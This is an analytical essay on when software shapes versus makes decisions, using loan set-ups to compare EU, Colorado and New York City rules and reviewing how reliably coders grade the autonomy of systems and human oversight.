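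Employers and agencies can also fairly argue that a tool is sometimes only one modest factor among many, and that a law treating every spreadsheet as high-risk would waste effort on harmless software. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* argues that Colorado's proposed rules could cover ordinary business activity that the statute was never meant to regulate, and that their definitions are broader than those in California and the EU's GDPR. Businesses that operate in several places also have to grade the same tool under differently worded tests, and can make honest mistakes.

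Sometimes a low grade reflects a real change. An employer might reduce the weight of a score so that it falls outside Local Law 144. If its recruiters then pay more attention to interviews, the law has given people a larger part in hiring. If only the written policy changes, the grade has become less valid, but the employer's website would look the same in either case.

Lawmakers can let an organisation grade its own system first and still make a low grade easier to check. Under the draft EU guidelines, a provider that claims an Article 6(3) exemption must write down which condition applies and why, explain why the system doesn't profile people, and enter the system in an EU database. Authorities can demand the explanation and penalise a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. New York City has no comparable record of tools that employers consider exempt. If Local Law 144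 had required one, Wright and colleagues could have separated the employers that claimed an exemption from those that said nothing, and examined the reasons for the claims.

### Three tests applied to the bank

The table below grades B to E under the EU's AI Act, Colorado's new law and the three limbs of New York City's definition. The city's law doesn't cover lending, so its column shows how the definition would apply if it did. The table assumes an essential loan to an individual and, except where it mentions a fixed rule, software that uses a statistical model to judge creditworthiness.

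The AI Act and Colorado's law hardly distinguish between the four set-ups, since both apply as soon as a score about the applicant matters to the decision. This makes them easier to apply consistently, but a reader who knows only that a system is high-risk or covered can't tell set-up B from set-up E. New York City's criteria separate some of the set-ups, but applying them requires facts about how officers weigh the output.

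| Set-up | EU AI Act, on the draft guidelines | Colorado, from January 2027 | New York City's limbs, if they covered loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: software adds a credit score | High-risk | Covered, unless the score is a trivial factor | Covered only if the score outweighs every other factor or overrules the officer's conclusion |
| C: software recommends, officer signs | High-risk | Covered, unless the recommendation is a trivial factor | Covered if the officer considers nothing else, gives the recommendation the most weight or lets it overrule other conclusions |
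| D: refusal takes effect after 24 hours | High-risk; the veto makes no difference | Covered | Covered for refusals that nobody reviews; otherwise as in C |
| E: software refuses and sends the letter | High-risk, but a fixed rule written by a person is probably not an AI system | Covered, probably even with a fixed rule | Covered, but probably not with a fixed rule |

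## Where does shaping a decision become making it?

An officer who reads a credit score, checks the payslips and refuses a loan has made a decision that software helped to shape. If the officer refuses everyone with a poor score and reads nothing else, it is more natural to say that the software decided. Data protection laws draw the boundary according to what the officer does, while laws in Colorado and New York City draw it according to how much the output counts. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead draw it causally, by asking whether the process could have produced the output without a person.

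### Gates and switches

Writers on automation often describe a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop". They use the phrases loosely, but Baum and Laux define them. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce an output without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default and the person can only step in to prevent, change or override them.

The officer in set-up C is in the loop because no refusal takes effect without a signature, while the officer in D is on the loop because refusals take effect unless the officer objects. On the one-line list of 2000, an approval requirement is level 5 and a veto window is level 6. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between these levels, and that the scale doesn't mark the change. Their reasoning also applies to the step from level 6 to level 7, where the person hears about an action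 only afterwards and can correct only later ones. The ten levels then fall into three groups: a person has to act (1 to 5), a person can stop the action (6), or a person can't stop it (7 to 10).

The difference between C and D matters most when officers have too much work. In C, unreviewed refusals pile up until a manager notices or the officer starts signing them without reading. Unreviewed refusals take effect in D, so no backlog forms from which anyone could notice the problem.

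A bank's description of its process can hide which arrangement it has. If unsigned applications in C lapse after 30 days and the bank treats lapsed applications as refused, an application is refused when the officer does nothing, so the approval requirement has become a 30-day veto window. Much the same happens without a formal limit if an applicant needs the money by Friday to buy a house and nobody looks at the file until Monday.

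An officer who clicks "approve" on every case without reading it is still in the loop but exercises no judgement. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and Baum and Laux take this to mean that the overseer must be prepared for the job and able to intervene. A trained officer in D with time to check each refusal could therefore protect applicants better than a hurried officer in C, even though D is more automated.

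### Judging with a machine or through it

Baum and Laux add a second dimension because two officers with the same position in a process can still reach their judgements in different ways. An arrangement is "complementary" if the person could in principle have formed the same judgement by other means. It is "hybrid" if they could not, because the machine's picture of the case is part of how they think about it. Either kind of judgement can occur in or on the loop, as these examples from the paper show.

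| | Complementary | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A judge weighs a reoffending risk score alongside the law and the facts of the case | A surgeon sees the boundaries between tissues through an augmented-reality display |
| On the loop | An operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard | An intensive-care doctor's sense of danger has come to depend on a warning system |

Imagine two officers in C who both override the software now and then, at the same rate. One read files unaided for ten years before the bank bought the software. The other joined last year and learned what a risky applicant looks like from its recommendations. If the software mistakes parental leave for unemployment, the newer officer may well make the same mistake, and so is a poor check on that error. The intensive-care doctor has a similar problem, since the system still influences the doctor's judgement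 when the doctor overrides it.

This dimension is hard to code because a lenient coder could call almost any arrangement complementary. Even the newer officer could in principle learn to assess files without the software. Baum and Laux accept that the distinction is a matter of degree and leave its measurement to empirical research. Their example of the judge is also less clear than it appears in the table. They cite work by Green and Chen showing that algorithmic risk assessments can change people's decisions, sometimes for the worse, even when a person formally decides. A judge who has just read a risk score may not be able to set it aside while considering the rest of the case.

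### Which decision?

Baum and Laux describe a car that needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for the route, and unable to intervene in the braking, so it makes no sense to ask whether the car as a whole has a human in the loop.

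An organisation can take advantage of this by grading the decision that makes its software look least important. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, once used software to sort visa applications into streams. According to *When Is a Decision Automated?*, the tool was defended as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". That may have been true of the final decision on each visa, but allocating an application is also a decision, and it could have affected who got a visa if officials treated some streams more sceptically than others. The Home Office promised a review and stopped using the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case, and the full details of the algorithm remain unknown.

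Organisations can also make this mistake innocently. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that organisations can more easily misjudge human involvement if they misidentify the decision. In one of its examples, a hospital's software sorts incoming patients by urgency. The ICO treats this sorting as an automated decision if it happens without meaningful human involvement, although doctors would presumably still choose each patient's treatment. Two coders could therefore agree on all the facts but reach opposite conclusions if one graded the choice of treatment and the other graded the order of the queue.

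Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, examine how Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a process has several stages. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications. Software refuses 300 outright and passes the other 700 to officers, each with a credit score. The officers refuse 200 and approve 500.

| Cases counted | Settled by software alone |
|---|---|
| All applications | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
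| Refusals | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Approvals | 0 of 500 (0%) |

The bank could truthfully announce that people decide most applications and approve every loan, even though the software made the decision for the 300 applicants whose files no officer opened. For the other 700, the software was decision support.

Binns and Veale also ask whether an effect has to occur before it counts as significant. The software could have refused any of the 1,000 applicants, so all of them were subject to a significant automated decision if potential effects count, but only 300 were if the effect has to occur. On a related problem, the ICO's draft guidance says that an organisation that can't confidently separate the people who will experience significant effects from those who won't should apply the legal safeguards to everyone.

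An early automated step can also rule out some results before a person sees the case. If the software caps a loan at £5,000 and the applicant asked for £20,000, the officer may be completely free to approve or refuse, but only up to £5,000. Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing the article for Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, suggests that the law's focus on the final decision may be the most significant problem the article identifies. Hildebrandt's example is software that estimates how much customers are willing to pay. People may use the estimate when deciding about insurance, housing or credit, and Article 22 doesn't protect the customer because a human makes the final decision.

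Binns and Veale concluded that courts and regulators would struggle to interpret Article 22 clearly, fairly and consistently in many realistic cases. A coder can avoid some of this difficulty by grading each stage of a decision separately and recording how many people's cases ended at each one.

### Cases close to the boundary

A score that one organisation sends to another is part of two processes. A credit agency's software can produce the score without anyone acting, but an officer may have to act before the bank refuses the loan. Baum and Laux say that their analysis doesn't settle whether such a score is legally a decision, which was the question in the SCHUFA case. An officer's freedom at one bank may also matter less if every local lender buys the same score and relies on it heavily, because an applicant could then see five different officers and get the same answer from each.

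A filter can decide cases that no person reviews. Suppose an employer's software ranks 600 job applicants and a recruiter reads the top 50. The recruiter may choose carefully among those 50, but the ranking is final for the other 550. The ICO's finding about solely automated decisions in recruitment comes from its report *Recruitment rewired*, which drew on evidence from more than 30 employers that had volunteered to talk to the regulator. According to *Algorithms in the hiring room*, an account of the findings by the law firm Browne Jacobson, most employers believe their tools only support decisions. The volunteers may not be typical, but they are unlikely to be the most careless employers.

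An officer's silence in D may follow a proper review or none at all. By Baum and Laux's definitions, even an officer who read the file and agreed made no causal difference to the refusal, which would have taken effect anyway. Baum and Laux still see value in the review because that officer would have stopped a bad refusal.

Software that summarises a file chooses what the officer sees, even if it gives no score and recommends nothing. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models this choice mathematically. An algorithm examines every fact about a case and shows a few of them to the person making the decision, who doesn't have time for the rest. A "sophisticated" decision-maker in the model also learns from which facts the algorithm chose to show. Suppose a loan summary mentions a steady income but no missed payments. An officer who knows that the software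 would have highlighted missed payments can infer that there probably weren't any. An officer who ignores how the software selects facts would treat the repayment history as unknown.

In the model, the algorithm's designer and the decision-maker want the same result. That might not be true if a bank pays its software supplier for each loan approved. Even if both mean well, a loan officer can't question an omission without knowing about it. Officers who can open the original file can check for omissions if they have time.

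People can also choose a threshold in advance, as when managers tell the software to refuse everyone who scores below 600. Baum and Laux count this as a form of being on the loop if the managers set the threshold for a particular use of a live system and can revise it after inspecting the results. If nobody can revise it, Baum and Laux treat it as part of the system's design. In both cases, the managers never consider individual applicants. Their threshold largely controls how many people the bank refuses, but the scoring model controls which people those are, so the software can reasonably be said to make the individual decisions under the managers' policy. A fixed income limit is closer to a decision by the managers.

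### Present but unable to disagree

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses "quasi-automation" for an otherwise automated process in which a person does little more than rubber-stamp the result. One example is police searches of air passengers. Software used booking records and social media to estimate how likely each passenger was to belong to a certain group of criminals, and police chose the probability above which they would search someone. Officers could in theory ignore a suggestion, but Wagner thought this very unlikely, partly because the police also used the searches to test whether the software was targeting the right people. Wagner based this judgement on conversations with people who knew the subject, not on a count of how often officers declined to search.

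Wagner cites studies of self-driving cars which found that drivers typically need about 10 seconds to regain basic control from the automation and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. In a sudden emergency, a driver may therefore be legally responsible for a car they can't yet control.

Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. The table applies them to the bank.

| Criterion | Sign of quasi-automation |
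|---|---|
| Time | The officer has two minutes for a complicated file |
| Qualification | The officer has no training in lending |
| Liability | The officer takes the blame when the software is wrong |
| Support | The officer gets no help with demanding work |
| Adaptation | The officer has to adapt to the software, which wasn't designed to serve the officer |
| Information | The officer can see the recommendation but not the payslips |
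| Agency | The officer can't change the result, or hardly ever does |

The criteria are useful questions, but Wagner gives no cut-offs or weights for turning the answers into a grade. Two coders who agree that four of the seven signs are present could therefore still disagree about whether C is quasi-automated. A lack of authority should count for more than a lack of support, because an officer without authority can't depart from the output however much help is available.

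Liability is the weakest sign that a person isn't really making the decision. Wagner reasons that an organisation may include a person mainly to take the blame. But surgeons carry heavy liability and plainly make decisions, and an officer who is liable for mistakes has a reason to read the file. Liability is stronger evidence when the officer also lacks time or authority.

The agency criterion requires that people regularly disagree with the machine. This would count against a bank with very accurate software. If the software is wrong about one applicant in 200, an officer who catches every error and makes none will override only 0.5% of recommendations.

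Wagner wants the rules for full automation to cover quasi-automation as well. To avoid those rules, a bank would then have to give its officers more time, training and authority rather than just add a signature.

### Four tests

The schemes and laws discussed so far suggest four ways to draw the boundary. Each gives the wrong answer in some cases.

| Test | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Must a person act? | A clerk has to type in the payslips before the software can refuse anyone. The process needs the clerk, but the clerk decides nothing. |
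| How much weight does the output have? | Software adds up the applicant's income, and the officer gives the total more weight than anything else. The software did the arithmetic and the officer decided. |
| Would the outcome differ without the output? | The software in E refuses exactly the people whom officers would have refused. It changes no outcomes, but no officer decided. |
| Could the person realistically depart from the output? | Software reports that the applicant is 17, and the bank doesn't lend to anyone under 18. The officer can't approve the loan, but the bank's rule is the reason. |

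A coder can usually apply the first test from a description of the process. The test separates C from D well, as long as the coder asks who has to act at the point of choice and ignores people who only supply data. But C gets the same grade whether the officer studies the file or signs without reading it.

No percentage of influence marks the point where shaping a decision becomes making it, because weight and outcome tests measure how strongly software shapes decisions, not whether it makes them. Suppose the score in B changes 30% of outcomes because it gives officers relevant information they didn't have. The officers still consider the score and decide, so the software has a large influence without making the decisions. In the table's version of E, the software makes every decision even though it has no influence.

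The fourth test comes closest to the ordinary meaning of making a decision, because a person who can't choose differently isn't choosing. Its main weakness is that a person may be able to depart from the output but never do so. An officer in C with an hour per file, good training and full authority might sign every refusal unread out of trust in the software. That officer passes the test even though the software settles the cases.

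The best approach combines two of the tests and adds a condition. For each applicant, the coder finds the last point at which the result could have changed and asks whether a person considered the case there and could realistically have chosen differently. If so, the software shaped the decision; otherwise, it made the decision or carried out a simple rule that somebody else had made. Influence is also worth reporting, as a separate figure.

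By this standard, the software decides for the 550 job applicants whom nobody looks at and for the borrowers whose refusals an officer signs without reading. It merely shapes the result when an officer in D properly reviews a refusal and lets it stand, even though under Baum and Laux's causal definitions the officer has no part in producing that refusal. Coders could reasonably disagree about whether an officer who relies on a machine-written summary had a realistic chance to choose differently. That officer has considered the applicant, but perhaps without the one fact that would have changed the answer.

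## Do different readers of the same document give the same grade?

A coder judging whether a person could have changed a decision usually has only a document to work from, such as a manual, a product description, a regulator's file or the software's source code. One way to test a scheme is to give several coders the same document and compare their grades. In such tests, agreement has ranged from near-perfect to little better than chance, partly because different teams measured it in different ways.

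### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of systems that two coders grade the same way. It can be misleading when most systems belong in one category. Suppose two coders read descriptions of 100 systems and label each one "support" if a person decides and "decide" if the software does.

| | Second coder: support | Second coder: decide |
|---|---|---|
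| First coder: support | 88 | 5 |
| First coder: decide | 5 | 2 |

The coders agree on 90 of the 100 systems, but they would agree on about 87 by chance. Each coder chose "support" 93 times and "decide" seven times. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would both choose "support" for about 86.5% of the systems (0.93 × 0.93) and "decide" for about 0.5% (0.07 × 0.07).

Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

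kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. It is 1 when coders always agree, 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often than that.

If the coders had instead agreed on 45 "support" and 45 "decide" labels and disagreed on the other 10, five in each direction, agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.80. The lower kappa in the first example reflects a real problem, because a regulator who wanted to know which systems make decisions would get a list of seven from each coder, with only two systems on both lists.

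Lopsided samples are common. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, graded 49 robots on a five-level scale and put 42 (86%) at level 1, where the surgeon keeps continuous control. A coder who graded every robot "1" without reading the files would match 86% of their grades but have a kappa of 0.

### The intraclass correlation

In its basic form, kappa counts a disagreement between levels 4 and 5 as heavily as one between levels 1 and 10. The intraclass correlation (ICC) takes account of distance. It treats grades as numbers and gives the share of their total variation that comes from differences between the systems:

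ICC = variation between systems / (variation between systems + variation between coders + remaining error)

This is the "absolute agreement" version, in which a coder who always grades higher than the other lowers the result.

Suppose one coder grades five systems 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another grades the same systems 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The variance between systems is 2.5, the variance between the coders' averages is 0.5, and there is no other error, so the ICC is 2.5 / 3, or 0.83. But the coders never gave any system the same grade, so their percentage agreement is 0 and their kappa is −0.19.

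Whether 0.83 or −0.19 better describes these coders depends on how their grades will be used. A researcher who wants to rank the systems can rely on either coder, because both put them in the same order. But a lawyer who needs to know which systems are above level 5 would get a different answer from each coder, because one puts no systems above that level and the other puts one.

The ICC has two further weaknesses. It assumes equal steps between levels, but the levels in these schemes may not be equally spaced. It also rises when a sample includes more extreme systems, even if the coders are no more careful, because their differences are then smaller relative to the variation between systems.

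### Online workers and short descriptions

The largest of these tests, reported in *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021), had 361 untrained workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, apply four schemes for classifying AI systems. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, had helped develop the schemes in discussions with the US Department of Homeland Security and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries.

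Each worker used one scheme, chosen at random from those in that round of the survey, to grade three to five systems, each described in a short paragraph. The workers took just under 11 minutes on average and produced 1,831 classifications in all. Three of the schemes had only two parts, autonomy and impact. Aiken called a grade consistent if at least 65% of the workers chose it, and accurate if it also matched the grade a few experts had settled on.

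The best of the three short schemes had these levels of autonomy:

- action: the software takes in information, reaches a decision and carries it out without a person;
- decision: the software produces a prediction or recommendation, and a person has to act on it;
- perception: the software flags information, and a person evaluates it, decides and acts.

Under this scheme, people graded autonomy consistently for only two of eight systems, compared with five for impact. Across the schemes, the systems whose autonomy level people agreed on tended to be at the highest level, where the software acts alone.

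One of the eight was a credit-scoring system much like those in set-ups B and C. According to the description, it calculates a score and recommends options for granting or denying the loan, and a person reviews both and decides. The workers did not agree on a grade for its autonomy. The software's recommendation suggests the level "decision", but the person's evaluation and final decision suggest "perception". When coders have to choose which of those facts to grade by, even careful readers will probably disagree.

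Impact may have been easier to grade because its levels refer to familiar consequences. CSET's *Classifying AI Systems Survey Instrument* includes financial harm under medium impact, for example, and threats to life under the top level. This can't be the whole explanation, since the workers didn't agree on the impact of the credit-scoring system either.

### Labels, summaries and thresholds

Aiken found that people graded autonomy better with the labels "action", "decision" and "perception" than with "high", "medium", "low" and "none". Descriptive labels plausibly help, since readers have to look up what "medium" means, but the two schemes also differed in other ways. The descriptive scheme had shorter definitions and no level for "none", and different people used it three months later. People graded autonomy nearly as well with a third scheme, which had similarly short definitions but the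 vague labels "significant", "some" and "minimal". The shorter definitions may therefore have helped more than the labels did. CSET's own summary, OECD's *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems*, reports only "some evidence" that descriptive labels help.

The evidence that a summary table helps is stronger. Everyone in this comparison used the high-to-none scheme, but only half received a one-page table summarising its levels. Those without the table matched the experts on 43% of their grades, and those with it did significantly better.

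The 65% threshold affects how bad the results look. Aiken chose it because, given the sample sizes, that level of agreement was enough to be confident that more than half of users would pick the same grade. Lowering the threshold to just over 50% more than doubled the number of systems with a consistent autonomy level under the action-decision-perception scheme.

But even 65% is a low threshold, because if 65% of people choose one level and 35% choose another, two people picked at random will agree only about 55% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). Aiken also calculated this pairwise agreement directly. It was 94% for the impact of a missile-defence system under two of the schemes, and 28% for the autonomy of two other systems under the high-to-none scheme, where choosing randomly among the four levels would produce 25% agreement.

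Although the workers had no stake in the answer, carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistent grades, because 94% of those who faced an attention check passed it. People who considered themselves familiar with AI were no more accurate than the rest. Eleven US government staff also took the survey, and they too agreed more often on impact (57% of grades were consistent) than on autonomy (29%). Eleven people are too few to settle the matter, but neither result suggests that a little expertise solves the problem.

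### The OECD's test

The fourth scheme in Aiken's experiment was an early version of one that the OECD was preparing for governments. It covered nine features of a system, including autonomy. The workers gave a consistent autonomy level to only one of seven systems, a program that predicts harmful drug interactions. About 76% of them chose medium, but the experts chose low.

Scientists evaluate the program's predictions before anything happens, so the experts' answer seems more reasonable. But the expert grades are an imperfect standard, because usually three to five experts graded each system, they disagreed on some, and CSET combined their answers into one. Aiken therefore considered accuracy a weaker test of a scheme than consistency.

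Early results had looked more promising. Notes that CSET prepared for the OECD (2021), based on 38 people and 114 classifications, listed autonomy among the features that people graded well, because a majority chose the right level for all but two systems. A bare majority is an easier standard than 65%, and the difference is enough to turn a fairly good result into a poor one. Many people also gave up. Of those who read a scheme's instructions but completed no classification, 76% had received the OECD's long scheme. People who finish a long questionnaire may be more careful than those who quit, in which case the published figures make the scheme look better than it is.

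The OECD then tested a revised version in a public consultation in June 2021. It received more than 850 responses, of which 151 were complete classifications of one of seven example systems (OECD, 2022). It measured consistency as the share of people who gave the same answer.

| Feature | Possible answers | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Whether personal data identify people | 2 | 85% |
| Who the system affects | 2 | 74% |
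| Risk to human rights and democratic values | 3 | 70% |
| Degree of human involvement | 3 | 58% |
| Level of autonomy | 3 | 56% |
| Quality of the data | 3 | 52% |

Features with two answers have an advantage, because the more popular answer can't get less than half of the votes. Among the features with three answers, the risk to human rights still did much better than autonomy. Of the features the OECD measured this way, only data quality did worse than autonomy.

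Twenty-six people graded a credit-scoring system, and no level of autonomy or of human involvement received more than half of the answers. This is surprising, because the four levels of autonomy in the final OECD scheme match the loan set-ups almost exactly. With no autonomy, a person can use or ignore the output, as in set-up B. With low autonomy, the software acts if a person agrees (C). With medium autonomy, it acts unless a person vetoes the action (D), and with high autonomy, it acts without a person (E).

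The survey offered three answers instead of four, which may have caused some of the trouble, but the description probably caused more. The OECD's published description covers how the system uses rules and repayment histories to assess whether an applicant is creditworthy, but leaves out who grants or refuses the loan. Two readers who fully understood the levels could still disagree because they imagined different banks. The OECD's experts chose low autonomy, so they must have imagined a bank like C.

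After the survey, the OECD marked features with inconsistent answers as suitable only where objective and consistent information is available. It did not mark autonomy, even though people had agreed less about it than about some of the marked features, such as whether the system could displace workers. The OECD may have considered autonomy too important to make optional, since it warns that highly autonomous systems raise policy problems when they perform critical functions.

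### Medical devices and their disclaimers

Agreement was far higher when two investigators graded medical devices from regulatory documents. They found 49 devices for clinicians that used machine learning and that the US medical regulator, the FDA, had approved by February 2020. Each investigator independently recorded the latest stage of a decision that the device automated, from gathering information to carrying out an action. Each also chose one of three levels of autonomy:

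- assistive: the clinician has to confirm or approve what the device provides;
- autonomous information: the device supplies information, such as a measurement of how well the heart pumps, that the clinician uses to decide;
- autonomous decision: the device makes the decision for its task, such as which scans a radiologist should read first.

The ICC was 0.70 for the stage (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.82) and 0.97 for autonomy (0.95 to 0.98). The stage figure is imprecise because there were only 49 devices. If these figures describe a single coder's grades, one-level disagreements on about 15 devices would produce an ICC of 0.70, and on about two devices an ICC of 0.97, according to a rough calculation from the final grades.

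The stage is harder to grade because analysing is difficult to distinguish from choosing. The investigators counted software that measures an interval in a heartbeat as analysis, and software that grades the density of breast tissue as choosing, although both turn a recording into a value. The density grade completes the doctor's task, while the interval is one input to a diagnosis, so the coder needs to know what the doctor's task was.

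Autonomy was easier to grade because the approval documents often contained the answer. The approval texts for the 23 assistive devices emphasised that the clinician was responsible for the final decision, or limited how far anyone should rely on the device. One warned doctors not to use the device "in lieu of full patient evaluation". Two coders looking for such a sentence will nearly always agree on whether it is there.

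The limiting language in a device's text doesn't describe how much the device contributes. Almost half of the devices that produced measurements were graded as assistive and the rest as autonomous information, because only some of their texts had this language. Similarly, a program that reports whether a heart recording shows signs of a heart attack was graded as assistive, while one that moves suspicious scans to the front of a radiologist's queue was graded as an autonomous decision.

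The investigators had good reason for the second grade, since the scan moves up the queue without anyone's approval. The first grade is less secure because it is based on an instruction to doctors, which the manufacturer may have written to satisfy a law on who can diagnose disease or to limit its own liability. A busy doctor may simply accept the program's report. The investigators acknowledged that they had graded each device's intended use, which may differ from its actual use in a clinic.

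High agreement here is therefore partly agreement about standard wording, much like agreement about whether a loan form has a box for a signature.

A follow-up, *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025), applied the same levels of autonomy to 104 devices that the FDA approved between May 2021 and April 2023.

| Level | 49 devices, approved by February 2020 | 104 devices, approved 2021 to 2023 |
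|---|---|---|
| Assistive | 47% | 52% |
| Autonomous information | 24% | 27% |
| Autonomous decision | 29% | 21% |

The follow-up attributes the large assistive share to caution among manufacturers and regulators, who it says prefer to support doctors' judgement rather than replace it. That may be correct, but a habit of writing disclaimers would produce the same percentages. The small shift towards assistive devices is not good evidence of a trend either, because chance could easily produce a difference of this size in samples of 49 and 104.

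### Written rules for borderline cases

Coders can also agree closely on a large and varied set of devices if the scheme settles awkward cases in advance. Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, sorted 1,482 entries on two regulators' lists into five functions, such as interpreting images and planning treatment. Two of the researchers classified the entries independently and agreed on 1,427 of them (96.3%), with a kappa of 0.94.

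Kappa is so high because the entries were spread over several categories, which kept chance agreement to about 40%, compared with 87% in the example of the 100 systems. The largest category held 56% of the entries. But the regulators' lists contain repeats. The American list includes successive versions of the same product, and combining these reduces its 1,357 entries to 1,063. Coders who agree about one version will presumably agree about the next, so the lists provide somewhat fewer independent tests of agreement than the number of entries suggests.

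The categories describe what a device does, not how much it contributes to a decision, so the result doesn't show that coders could grade autonomy equally well. The method is still a useful example of how written rules can settle ambiguous cases. Software that analyses a scan and alerts a doctor could count as image interpretation or decision support, but a rule assigns it to decision support if its main output is an alert or a risk estimate. Another rule assigns software that outlines organs on a scan to image interpretation unless it also produces a treatment plan.

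A loan scheme could use the same approach, with a rule such as "If staff must refuse every applicant below a certain score, grade the score as a recommendation." Coders would then not have to debate whether the score in B had become a recommendation, provided the document mentioned the instruction to staff.

### Reading the source code

A manufacturer can add a disclaimer to a document without changing the product, but the source code controls what the software does. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) grades AI agents by inspecting their code without running them, which is cheaper than testing the agents and avoids the risk that one will do damage during the test.

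They looked at ten applications built with AutoGen, a free software framework for creating agents. Three researchers gave each application a lower, middle or higher grade on five attributes:

- actions: whether the agent can only talk, can use specific tools, or can run any code it writes;
- environment: how far the agent can reach into the computer and the internet;
- orchestration: whether the steps are fixed in advance, flexible within limits, or unlimited;
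- human-in-the-loop: whether the agent always consults a person, consults one about when to stop, or never does;
- observability: whether users can see what the agent is doing.

Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, was 0.64 across all the attributes. For individual attributes, it ranged from 0.30 for actions to 0.67 for orchestration. The last two columns of the table are rough estimates based on the final grades that the researchers agreed on.

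| Attribute | Kappa | Chance agreement | Percentage agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 0.67 | 38% | 80% |
| Human-in-the-loop | 0.65 | 54% | 84% |
| Environment | 0.60 | 54% | 82% |
| Observability | 0.47 | 50% | 74% |
| Actions | 0.30 | 68% | 78% |

Coders agreed well on the human-in-the-loop grade because AutoGen's setting for human input has three possible values, "always", "terminate" and "never", which correspond to the three grades. A coder only has to find the setting and read it, though an application with several agents may contain more than one.

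Developers can add their own tools or connect other frameworks, so no single setting determines which actions an agent can take. One coder may miss these additions or judge their power differently from another. For observability, coders had difficulty deciding whether a log that helps developers also gives ordinary users a meaningful view of the agent.

However, the low kappa for actions exaggerates the disagreement. Eight of the ten applications ended up with the higher grade and two with the middle one, so chance agreement was high. The researchers probably agreed more often on actions than on observability. The sample is also so small that if one researcher had changed one grade, kappa for actions could have moved by about 0.2. We can be fairly confident that a named setting is easier to grade than an open-ended list of abilities, but not that the gap in kappa is as wide as 0.65 against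 0.30.

Coders can also misgrade an agent when they read its code. An agent set to "always" asks a person for input after every step, but if the developer has also set up an automatic reply, the agent may continue after a delay when nobody answers. The person can then veto a step during the delay, but the agent doesn't need approval to continue. Coders who check only the main setting will agree on a grade for autonomy that is too low.

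Applications with several agents cause a similar problem. In two of the ten, one agent consulted a person while the agents doing the work ran without a person involved. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several ways of finding information. They suggest the answer may depend on what kinds of action need approval, which the setting doesn't record.

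### Why the results differ

The table below lists the main results. The figures in the last column are on different scales, so they can't be used to rank the tests.

| Test | Coders | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiken, best short scheme | Online workers | Short descriptions of 8 systems | 2 systems reached the 65% threshold for autonomy |
| OECD | Volunteers in a public consultation | Short descriptions of 7 systems | 56% average consistency for autonomy |
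| Approved medical devices | Two investigators | Regulatory documents for 49 devices | ICC of 0.97 for autonomy and 0.70 for stage |
| Rowe and colleagues | Two of the three authors | 1,482 entries on regulators' lists | Kappa of 0.94 for function |
| Cihon and colleagues | Three researchers | Source code of 10 applications | Kappa of 0.65 for human-in-the-loop and 0.30 for actions |

The online workers saw their scheme for the first time and finished in minutes, while the investigators who graded medical devices had developed the three levels of autonomy as part of the same project. People who write a scheme together share an understanding of it that they may not write down, and these investigators may also have adjusted the levels to suit the devices they were grading. Their agreement of 0.97 shows that two people can apply the levels consistently, but someone with only the written definitions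 might do worse.

The material being graded also differed. Approval documents follow a common format and state what a device is for. Code for a single framework uses the same setting names. The survey descriptions covered systems from missile defence to a board game and sometimes left out who acts on the output. Aiken found that grades varied more when a description gave no specific use.

Even a uniform set of documents can have gaps. Nearly a third of the medical approvals didn't mention machine learning, so the reviewers had to look elsewhere to decide which devices to include. They disagreed about inclusion only in these cases, when one reviewer had found a key fact on a manufacturer's website or a similar source and the other had not. Better definitions of the levels wouldn't remove such disagreements, because they arise when reviewers have read different sources.

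Agreement also depends on the number and wording of the levels. Coders agree more easily when they choose among three levels than among ten. Putting set-ups B and C in a single "support" category would spare coders the hardest choice in the credit-scoring example, but the grade would no longer show whether the software recommends a result.

These differences all occur together, so we can't tell how much each one contributes. Aiken's experiment varied the summary grid by itself, but no test has done the same for the other features. A useful next experiment would give online workers the medical approvals and the investigators' definitions. If the workers agreed almost as closely as the investigators did, most of the investigators' agreement would be due to the documents.

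Published grades can also hide disagreement. Rowe and colleagues settled all 55 of their differences by discussion, and the medical investigators and Cihon's team also published agreed grades. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it can also let the more senior or more stubborn coder win. Agreement before discussion is the useful measure of reliability, and all three teams reported it. Some schemes have no such figure yet. Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, presents a scale with no empirical validation and notes that its example systems may span neighbouring levels depending on how a clinic uses them, so coders may disagree about where to place them.

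### What coders can grade from a loan manual

Coders did best at grading features they could find in the material: a named setting, a sentence stating a limit, or a type of output with a written rule for borderline cases. They did worse when they had to infer who acts on an output or list everything a system could do.

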